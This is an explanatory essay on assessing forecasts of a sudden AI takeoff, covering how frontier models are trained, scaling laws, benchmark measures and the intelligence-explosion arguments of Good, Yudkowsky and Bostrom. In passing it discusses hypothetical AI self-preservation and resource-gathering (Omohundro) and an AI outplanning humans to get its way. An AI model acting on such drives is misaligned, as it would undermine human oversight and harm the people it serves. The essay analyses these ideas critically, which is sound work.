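# Judging forecasts of sudden superhuman AI by how AI systems are trained

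## How frontier models are trained and what a sudden jump would mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff. Some forecasters expect it to take a few years, others months or even days. Many of the short forecasts rely on a capability jump, which is a gain in ability much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the same step in time or training resources. AI systems get most of their abilities from training, so such a forecast is largely a claim about training. A grounded forecast includes the training steps, resources and measured relations through which the predicted ability would arise.

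A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day, is a neural network. It uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training runs the network on examples, computes a number that measures how badly it did, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower that number. The stages of training differ mainly in how that number is computed.

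### The stages of training

In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next token in a body of text. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which is high when the network gave little probability to the token that followed. The text needs no human labels, so the dataset can be enormous. The training data for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, contained more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The sources include the web archive Common Crawl, pages gathered by OpenAI's own crawler, conversations with users, and synthetic text written by earlier OpenAI models.

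Besides data, pretraining requires compute, the amount of calculation. It is hard to find out how long pretraining takes for frontier models. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, gives neither compute nor duration. Open projects publish more. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models whose largest member has 32 billion parameters, puts pretraining at about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs (the processors that do most AI calculation). Frontier companies train larger models on larger clusters, so this figure gives at most an order-of-magnitude estimate of how long their pretraining takes.

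Fine-tuning then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on worked answers to instructions. Preference training uses pairs of answers and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Good examples are scarcer than compute at this stage, and OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create samples of real knowledge work for Astra. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, everything after pretraining took about nine days, with many runs repeated at different settings.

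Those nine days include the start of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task and training adjusts it towards the attempts that a grader scores highly. The tasks that matter most here have checkable answers, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known solution or writing a program that must pass tests. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores do not differ, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The Olmo team therefore removed problems that the model already solved too often, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

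RL takes more computation than pretraining to obtain a training signal. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts six operations per parameter for each token in pretraining. For each token of an RL attempt, it counts the same six for the update, plus one pass through the network to generate the token and another to compare it with a reference copy of the model. Each pass takes about two operations per parameter, so the total is roughly ten. Generation is also slow because the model must produce its attempts one token at a time. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a small project that adapted existing models to Cantonese, generation took about 81% of the time of a typical step in the main RL stage for the 8-billion-parameter model. Attempts by the project's larger model averaged about 3,700 tokens. A simple right-or-wrong grader gives one score for an entire attempt,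 whereas pretraining gives a signal at every token.

That project used 1,697 GPU-hours on RL with checkable answers and 327 on all its other stages combined, but it did not include pretraining from scratch, so the ratio does not apply to frontier training. Olmo 3 is a better guide to how long RL takes. Its final RL runs took about five days, and the team later continued the best one for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce an improved model. These figures do not show whether more RL keeps improving ability at a predictable rate, which is covered with the benchmark jumps of 2024 to 2026.

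A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its performance can still improve. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and a longer chain uses more inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Users can buy more of it. Performance also depends on the software around the model, often called a harness or scaffold, which supplies tools, runs the loop of actions and decides what stays in the model's working memory. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, describes a new feature of the company's coding product Codex that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work once its working memory has filled. The announcement also reports each score at the effort setting that gave the highest result. A published score therefore reflects the model, the amount of inference compute and the harness, and a company can change the last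 two quickly without retraining the model.

### What scaling laws predict

For pretraining there is a measured relation between what goes in and what comes out. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of model size, of data and of compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula that most later work starts from:

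L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^b is the loss added by finite data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, a and b to the results of many runs. The compute for a run, C, is about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger network and more data.

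The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a figure in the paper and traced the error to rounding and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. Their own fit is L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366. Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test their result, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The size penalty comes to 0.082 and the data penalty to 0.075, which gives a loss of about 1.97. Now multiply compute by ten, and again, dividing each budget between size and data in the best way:

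| Training compute | L − E | L | Fall in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (about 6 × 10^23 operations) | 0.157 | 1.974 | – |
| 10 times as much | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100 times as much | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, L − E. With the best split of compute between model size and training data, L − E falls as C to the power −0.178, so the proportional fall depends only on the ratio between two compute budgets. Halving L − E takes about 49 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 49, or some 2,400 times in all. Each further fall of the same number of points takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before (see the last column).

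The power-law shape has held up well. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found it even in small networks trained on random walks through artificial graphs, data with none of the statistical structure of language. In nearly every case, a power law fitted far better than an exponential curve. In the same paper's tests, the two-variable formula above often fitted worse than the alternatives. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used this formula to predict the loss of large runs from small ones and found that the errors grew with the gap in compute.

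Estimates of the exponents depend on whether the fit includes E, the floor below which loss cannot fall. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed published values and found that nearly all studies that leave out E report an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. Taken literally, this means that a millionfold increase in compute would halve the whole loss. But if E makes up 1.82 of a loss of 1.97, no increase in compute could halve it. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that omitting E can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Some predictions have still worked. The *Logarithmic-time Schedules* survey reports that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. That fit included a floor and used compute as its only variable, which may be why it could be extrapolated further than the two-variable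 formula can.

Scaling laws were influential despite their small exponents. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that they held over so many orders of magnitude that a developer could test an expensive plan on cheap models. For forecasters, it also matters that the curve has no point where a little more compute makes loss plunge. But the formula predicts loss, not abilities. The later discussion of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew considers whether abilities follow loss smoothly.

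### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

The curve can also shift when developers find a better way to use the same compute. Kaplan's team had advised using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to enlarge the model, making it 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and beat it on a wide range of tests.

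Algorithmic efficiency measures such gains. It is higher when a given level of performance takes less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses the switch from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's as a compute multiplier, which is the compute a run used divided by the compute the better method needs to reach the same loss. The multiplier is about two for Gopher's size and data, using the corrected formula above. It varies with the compute budget because the two rules recommend increasingly different models as budgets grow, so an efficiency gain measured on small models may differ on large ones.

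Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with ten times the hardware and a method twice as efficient has twenty times the effective compute. The concept is useful because better methods and more chips can substitute for one another, but it also makes it easy to argue in a circle. Efficiency is defined by performance, so a forecaster can relabel any surprising gain as a rise in effective compute after the fact. That explains the gain only if someone can identify the change in method and measure its effect separately.

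Developers also don't always aim for the lowest loss per unit of training compute. Hoffmann's team recommended a balance of about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The Olmo team trained their 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase, or about 170 per parameter.

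### Two measures of ability

Since loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, forecasters need other measures, and two recur in arguments about takeoff.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on each task several times, fits a curve of success probability against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The result averages over tasks of similar length on which the model's success can vary widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5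 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. A model usually finishes a task much faster than the human did. The estimates are also imprecise. A METR staff member's note (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. The same note puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

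The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, or standardised tests. The method comes from school examinations, where pupils who sat different papers need comparable marks. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, and the model's expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no natural zero, so a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130. The calculation uses no information about compute or release dates, so researchers can test the index against both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that describes the method, proposes using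 it to detect accelerations in AI progress.

### What "sudden" can mean

Forecasts and reports use the word for at least three different things.

Progress can be sudden relative to resources, when a small addition of compute, data or training brings a large gain in ability. This would be the most striking kind of sudden progress because it would break the measured relation between inputs and results. Someone who predicts it has to explain which relation would fail, or which new method would produce more ability from the same resources.

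Progress can be sudden in time, with a large gain arriving within weeks or months, even if the relation between compute and loss stays the same. If a company multiplies its compute by 100 in a year, the formula above predicts that loss will fall as much in that year as it would have over several years of slower investment. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes speed from continuity. It counts a takeoff as continuous so long as very powerful systems precede incredibly powerful ones, even when the gap between them is short. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress one advance delivers, and finds that advances worth more than about ten years are rare in the history of technology. This measure is useful for checking claims about dates, but an advance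 can arrive years ahead of the past trend and still be as large as the spending on it would predict.

The time each training stage takes limits how quickly AI systems can improve. If pretraining takes weeks to months and a substantial RL run takes days to weeks, anyone forecasting a leap within days must either attribute it to inference compute and better harnesses or explain how training would become so much faster.

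The same gain in capability can also look more sudden on one test than on another. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a shallow slope and ARC-AGI with a steep one. Under its formula, when a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Anyone who watched only ARC-AGI would report a leap, and would then see the scores flatten near the top while capability kept rising.

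Forecasts of a sudden jump can also be ambiguous about when it would happen. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, distinguishes two hypotheses about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. The sudden emergence hypothesis is that AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until one step produces an extremely capable one. The explosive aftermath hypothesis is that capabilities grow explosively once AGI exists, however it came about. The phrase "hard takeoff" can refer to either (wiki entry *Sudden emergence*).

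Sudden emergence of general AI does not imply explosive growth afterward, or vice versa. General AI could arrive by small, well-predicted steps and then speed up research so much that growth became explosive. It could also arrive in one surprising step and then improve slowly, because each further gain needed more chips and longer training runs. Scaling laws and the record of past models are evidence about sudden emergence, since both concern how abilities arise from training. Explosive growth depends mostly on how much automated research would speed up AI progress, which cannot be determined from a smooth loss curve.

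## Six tests for a forecast of sudden capability

When a loss curve cannot settle whether a forecast of sudden progress is right, a reader can still check what the forecast is based on and whether that relates to how developers train AI systems. The six questions below combine ideas from earlier work on forecasting and are not an established method. They also apply to forecasts that progress will stop.

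| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| SOURCE | Which training step, and which signal within it, would produce the ability? |
| RESOURCES | How much compute, data and time would that take, and do they exist? |
| MEASURE | Relative to what is the jump sudden? |
| FIT | Does the same mechanism reproduce the record of past models? |
| DEPENDENCE | Which premise carries the conclusion, and does it survive a change of method? |
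| EXPOSURE | What observation would count against the forecast? |

### Earlier catalogues of prediction errors

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, with poor results. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined 95 predictions that gave a date. Excluding dates after 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. More than a third of the predictors expected AI 15 to 25 years from when they were writing, and predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats and feedback comes quickly, and AI forecasting offers neither. The paper therefore suggests ways to judge the argument instead of the person. These are restating the prediction so that it could turn out false, identifying its hidden assumptions,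 using evidence where there is any, and marking the points that rest only on the expert's judgement. The EXPOSURE and DEPENDENCE tests come largely from this paper.

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blamed four fallacies for the field's repeated overconfidence:

- People take success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards the moon.
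- People assume that what is hard for humans is hard for machines. Researchers at Google DeepMind called Go one of the most challenging domains, but holding a conversation or walking down a crowded pavement had proved harder to automate.
- Researchers give programs and benchmarks names that assume what they still have to show. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, called such names "wishful mnemonics" in 1976.
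- People assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine with the brain's computing capacity would need only the right software.

The last of these fallacies is more a disputed theory of mind than an error in reasoning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems without bodies have since become competent at coding, mathematics and medicine, which is evidence against the stronger versions of the claim that intelligence needs a body. Sceptics can also commit the other fallacies. Mitchell's examples of what machines could not do describe the systems of 2021, and anyone who treats them as permanent limits has mistaken what seems basic to humans for a fact about machines.

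SOURCE draws most on "training stories", which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed in 2021. He wanted anyone with a plan for safe AI to explain what kind of model their training should produce, and why it would produce that model rather than another that performs equally well. It is reasonable to ask the same two questions of a forecaster who expects a superhuman model.

Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, list what AGI forecasting still lacks. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can score the forecasters on it. Single teams or individuals build most of the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between systems soon after release. Extrapolating a trend assumes continuity, so it cannot reveal a breakthrough or a plateau in advance. (Language models wrote most of the review's text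 and RAND staff checked it, so it is safer as a guide to the literature than as an independent judgement.)

### The tests in use

An ordinary claim can be a good answer to SOURCE. "Reinforcement learning on programming tasks with automatic tests will make models better at longer programming tasks" names a stage of training and a grader. "At some point the system will understand its own code and rewrite itself" names neither. McDermott suggested that programmers who call a routine UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes that it implements understanding. Similarly, if a forecast says a model will "wake up" or "become strategic", replacing that phrase with G0034 shows how much of the explanation is left.

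Comparisons with the brain often fail here too. Mitchell quotes the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said that networks with billions of connections were a few orders of magnitude short of the brain's trillions and that hardware engineers would close the gap. His comparison specifies the network's size but not a training signal. The missing signal matters a good deal for superhuman ability, because someone or something has to grade work that no human can do. Some forecasters answer that a future method will solve this problem, and such forecasts need separate treatment.

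The RESOURCES test uses Armstrong and colleagues' distinction between grind and insight. Grind is work that can be done with enough effort and money, and people can often schedule it fairly well. Insight requires a new idea, and nobody knows how to predict when one will come. The paper's example is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem unsolved since the nineteenth century. Many forecasts depend on both, and the time and money needed for the grind can be estimated. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the training compute of frontier models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years. They also estimate that the largest training runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion, so a forecast that requires a thousand times the compute next year would, at similar prices, require spending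 $100 billion to $1 trillion on one run.

MEASURE applies to effects on society as well as to benchmarks such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an imaginary AI whose "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though researchers can observe it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the rate of growth is the same as before.

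Definitions of takeoff also differ in what they measure. Sarma and colleagues contrast two of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence and calls minutes to days fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures economic growth and calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If a laboratory went from human-level AI to superintelligence in a week without selling anything, Bostrom's definition would immediately classify the takeoff as fast, but Christiano's would leave the question open until world output changed. A forecast has to specify its measure in advance, because a forecaster who chooses one afterwards can nearly always find one that agrees with the forecast.

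FIT tests a forecast's proposed mechanism against past models. Given the resources and methods used to build them, the mechanism should predict roughly the abilities they had and the long periods without dramatic change. If a forecaster thinks that greater size will tip a model into general intelligence, the theory should also explain why earlier increases in size did not.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a related check for patterns with no stated cause, which is to ask whether the pattern would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. They apply it to the economist Robin Hanson's argument that past revolutions, including agriculture and industry, can be used to predict when the next one will come. A different climate or a Europe without large coal reserves could have moved those revolutions by centuries, so the intervals between them look accidental. Moore's law, the steady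 growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does much better on this check.

A model that links progress to research effort can match the past record and still predict a break from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a fast takeoff, once asked why hardware should keep doubling every year and a half if the minds designing it ran a million times faster. The question is fair, since the doubling time presumably depends on that effort. Analogies offer much weaker support for a forecast. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes "reference class tennis", in which one side says that AI will be slow because computers were and the other says that it will be fast because the atomic bomb was. Neither comparison is based on how AI systems are trained, though the base rate of sudden jumps in technology is a useful starting point.

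For DEPENDENCE, there is now some evidence on how often people leave out the important premise. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one premise the speaker had not stated. Speakers stated about 95% of their forecasts but left about a third of their causal premises implicit. In disputes about existential risk, the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and causes, and much less over values. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the language models had to infer the unstated premises, on the assumption that each speaker was coherent. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

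The missing premise is often the one needed to get from "could" to "would". Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that an AI built for almost any goal would try to improve itself, protect itself and gather resources. Armstrong and colleagues accept as nearly certain the weaker claim that an AI could end up behaving this way. The stronger claim, that it very likely would, needs further assumptions about the goals of real systems and the competitive pressures on them, and humans are a counterexample because many of them don't behave this way. Forecasts of a sudden leap can likewise treat an argument that a leap could happen as if it showed that one very likely would.

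The second half of the test is to change the method. Moore's law continued while engineers replaced one hardware technology with another, so it did not depend on any one of them. An argument about hand-written programs, or about a particular way of training networks, may not carry over when developers change how they build AI. Numerical forecasts should be tested the same way, by changing their inputs. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts based on the computing capacity of the brain can shift by decades when one poorly known estimate changes modestly.

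The EXPOSURE test is needed because vague predictions are hard to prove wrong. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, published a book of predictions in 1999, many of them for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split those into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers to rate. About 42% of the volunteers' assessments were "true" or "weakly true". Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned scored him at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The volunteers' figure is respectable for ten-year predictions, but the gap between their scores and those of the commissioned reviews shows how much the wording left open to interpretation.

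Sceptical arguments can be just as unclear about what they rule out. Bruce Edmonds, a researcher in social simulation, used a mathematical theorem to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. A machine could still beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so the argument rules out almost nothing that people care about, although it sounds like a proof that superintelligence is impossible.

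Christiano's prediction about output is a good example of exposure, because a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it would refute him. But output now doubles about every 25 years, and a one-year doubling would come too late for the forecast to be useful. Yudkowsky also expects regulation to keep useful AI from affecting output figures until very late. An earlier signal, such as the share of AI research done by AI systems, would be better, though Sarma and colleagues point out that more automation may only keep progress at its present pace.

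### A year of progress in a weekend

Suppose someone claims that a model that took 90 days to train will become a year more advanced over a weekend, on the same hardware. Simple arithmetic is then enough to apply the SOURCE and RESOURCES tests. The figures below are assumed, not measured.

Start with the size of a year's progress. Take fivefold growth in training compute, the middle of the range that Sarma and colleagues give, and assume that better methods triple algorithmic efficiency each year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold. The present model has had one run's worth, a model a year ahead would have had 15, and the weekend must supply the other 14. Two days on the same hardware amount to 2/90 of a run. The necessary gain in efficiency is

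14 ÷ (2/90) = 14 × 45 = 630

At a threefold improvement each year, developers would take nearly six years to find a gain of that size. The claim therefore requires about six years of improvement in methods to be available by Friday evening, so that a year of progress can happen by Monday. By comparison, switching from the Kaplan team's training advice to the Hoffmann team's gave a gain of about a factor of two at the size of the Gopher model.

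Both assumed inputs are soft, and the answer moves a lot with them:

| Length of the original run | Year's progress = 4 times the effective compute | 15 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 45 | 210 | 435 |
| 90 days | 135 | 630 | 1,305 |
| 180 days | 270 | 1,260 | 2,610 |

The calculation also assumes that the old training still counts. If the new method has to start from scratch, the weekend must supply all 15 runs' worth and the figure rises to 675. More importantly, the calculation assumes that effective compute in a long training run is the right measure of "a year more advanced". A defender of the claim could dispute that in several ways.

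The defender's best reply is probably to point to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. If most of a year's gain comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the 90-day run is the wrong comparison. The Olmo team's final RL runs took about five days, so fitting one into a weekend would require a speedup of only 2.5 times, rather than 630. The defender would then need evidence that one extra run of this kind is worth a year of progress.

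A forecast of sudden capability could also rest on more inference compute or a better harness, since either could raise scores over a weekend without retraining. The size of the gain depends on the task, and a developer can easily measure it by giving a current model more time and plotting the result.

A defender might also say that AI systems had been working on better methods for months and only put the result into use that weekend. This is coherent, but it changes the claim, because the forecast should then include those months of research. Finally, a defender could argue that ability stops tracking effective compute near some threshold, so that a little training has a huge effect. FIT applies here, because the defender has to explain why earlier models trained through the same kind of range without such an effect.

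So 630 is not an upper limit on what could happen. It is the size of the gain that the forecaster has to explain.

### Foreseeing the end without the path

Yudkowsky argues that a forecast can be sound without this kind of detail. A beginner playing a chess master cannot predict the master's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the master. But the beginner can be almost certain of losing, because the master is much better and is trying to win. On this view, a person can likewise predict that an AI far better than humans at planning would get its way against them, without knowing how it will work or what it will do.

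There are reasons beyond the chess example to let a forecast leave out the training method. Each added detail is one more thing that can be wrong, so a forecaster who is asked for a method may get it wrong and still be right about the outcome. Yudkowsky has complained that when he sketches one scenario to show that something is possible, critics treat it as the foundation of his whole view and think they have refuted him when they find an unlikely step. Forecasters also don't always need to know the path. Anyone in 1850 could have argued from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but no one could have drawn the aircraft, so a rule that rejected every prediction without a blueprint would have rejected a correct one.

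The tests should not require an argument about where AI development will end to describe a training run, and the lack of a known path is not evidence that progress will be slow. But a forecast of speed or date does depend on the path. A beginner playing a chess master can predict that he will lose, but not whether the game will last 20 moves or 60. To estimate that, he would need to know how past games between beginners and masters unfolded and how long they usually took.

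The chess analogy also assumes a player who is already a master. Forecasts of takeoff concern how a weaker system reaches that level, and "sudden" describes that path. Knowing that you would lose to a master does not help you predict when a promising child will become one. Most of these tests do not apply to someone who claims only that superintelligence would defeat humanity, since that claim does not concern suddenness. But the chess argument does not support adding "within days" or "by 2028" to it.

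A defender of the forecast can try to justify the predicted speed with general considerations, for example that computer chips switch much faster than neurons fire. This is reasonable, but it introduces a mechanism, so one can then ask which parts of AI development faster thinking would speed up and how much development time is spent waiting for training runs to finish.

### Why a forecast can pass and still be wrong

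A forecast that passes these tests can be checked, but it may still be wrong. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name, would have done fairly well on several of them. Its organisers, who included John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, were among the best-qualified people alive. They stated their resources (ten people for two months), divided the problem into parts and suggested simple models for some of the parts. They expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including using language and forming abstractions, and this could be checked after one summer. The problems turned out to be far harder than they thought.

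Ten years after the Dartmouth proposal, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy. He argued largely from its pattern of early success followed by disappointment, and much of what he predicted came true. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, by any reasonable measure available at the time, the Dartmouth proposal should have been more reliable than Dreyfus's predictions. They describe their own tools as giving "only weak evidence".

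In hindsight, the Dartmouth group's mistake falls under DEPENDENCE. They assumed that a computer that could do difficult mathematics would soon manage ordinary English, because people find English easier. Asking them in 1955 for their hidden assumptions might not have helped, since nobody yet had a reason to doubt this one.

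## The early argument for an intelligence explosion

The best-known argument for a sudden leap to superintelligence comes from I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

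Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, in a passage quoted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He was wrong about the date, but that does not refute his prediction of an intelligence explosion, which he expected only once such a machine existed.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises or steps:

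1. People will build a machine that surpasses every human in all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can.
4. The better machine can make a further improvement of similar or greater size, and so can each of its successors.
5. Each round is quick, because no slow or scarce input holds it up.

In his famous passage, Good goes from the third step straight to the explosion, without stating the fourth. The philosopher David Chalmers later called a version of that step the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

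Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question online in late 2008. Yudkowsky, whom *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes at length, argued that an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms would be improving the process that produces its improvements. In evolution and human engineering, that process stays roughly constant while its products change. He expected a self-improving system either to run out of improvements quickly or to "go FOOM". Anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

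Five years later, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treated the size of the returns as an open problem. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies out if it leads to fewer. A sceptic who puts the equivalent figure for AI below 1 might say that performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. Suppose an AI invests 1,000 units of work, and in each later round invests 1,000 units plus the previous round's return. With natural logarithms, the return is 6.908 units in the first round and 6.915 in the second, and it rises by less than 0.00001 in the third. Yudkowsky argued for returns far above 1, partly from human evolution, which is discussed below.

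### Bostrom's relation

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the argument into one relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. The system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R. Bostrom expected optimisation power to climb steeply after the system starts to do most of the work of improving itself, a point he called the crossover.

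Suppose a system does all of this work, with effort proportional to its intelligence, so that O = I. I starts at 1, and the unit of time is how long I would take to double at its starting pace. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, with R = 1/I, then dI/dt = I² and I = 1/(1 − t). If recalcitrance rises, with R = I², then dI/dt = 1/I and I = √(1 + 2t).

| Time | Intelligence if R = 1/I | Intelligence if R = I² |
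|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.67 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.73 |
| 10 | – | 4.58 |

Constant recalcitrance gives ordinary exponential growth. The relation therefore predicts an explosion or a slowdown depending on a function that nobody has measured.

Bostrom's own example has the same weakness. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that in this example intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. One can reproduce these figures, to within rounding, by assuming that recalcitrance is the inverse of intelligence (R = 1/I), that outsiders contribute a constant effort equal to the system's own at the start, and that the outsiders alone would double its intelligence every 18 months. If recalcitrance instead stays constant and the starting pace is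 the same, intelligence triples in 18 months.

The evidence on whether recalcitrance rises or falls is mixed. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that costs in many industries fall as cumulative production grows, which looks like falling recalcitrance. But some of that decline reflects technological progress elsewhere, and the returns from optimising a system often diminish as effort accumulates.

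The relation also provides a check on Yudkowsky's claim that growth between a fizzle and an explosion needs a delicate balance. Suppose R = I^0.1, so that recalcitrance rises by about 7% whenever intelligence doubles. The tenth doubling then takes a little under twice as long as the first. Growth can therefore slow gently over many doublings without the exact balance that only perfectly exponential growth needs.

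Bostrom's relation treats intelligence as one quantity with known units, but no such scale exists. Suppose the system in the middle column of the table takes a test on which its error rate is 1/I. Its score, 1 − 1/I, equals t, so it rises in a straight line from zero to 100% while I goes to infinity. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published by Yudkowsky's research institute MIRI after a sceptical talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, argues that avoiding the phrase "general intelligence" changes the debate little. More working memory and faster thinking help people with almost any demanding task. This is a fair reason to rank minds as more or less capable, but a growth equation needs amounts, which a ranking does not provide.

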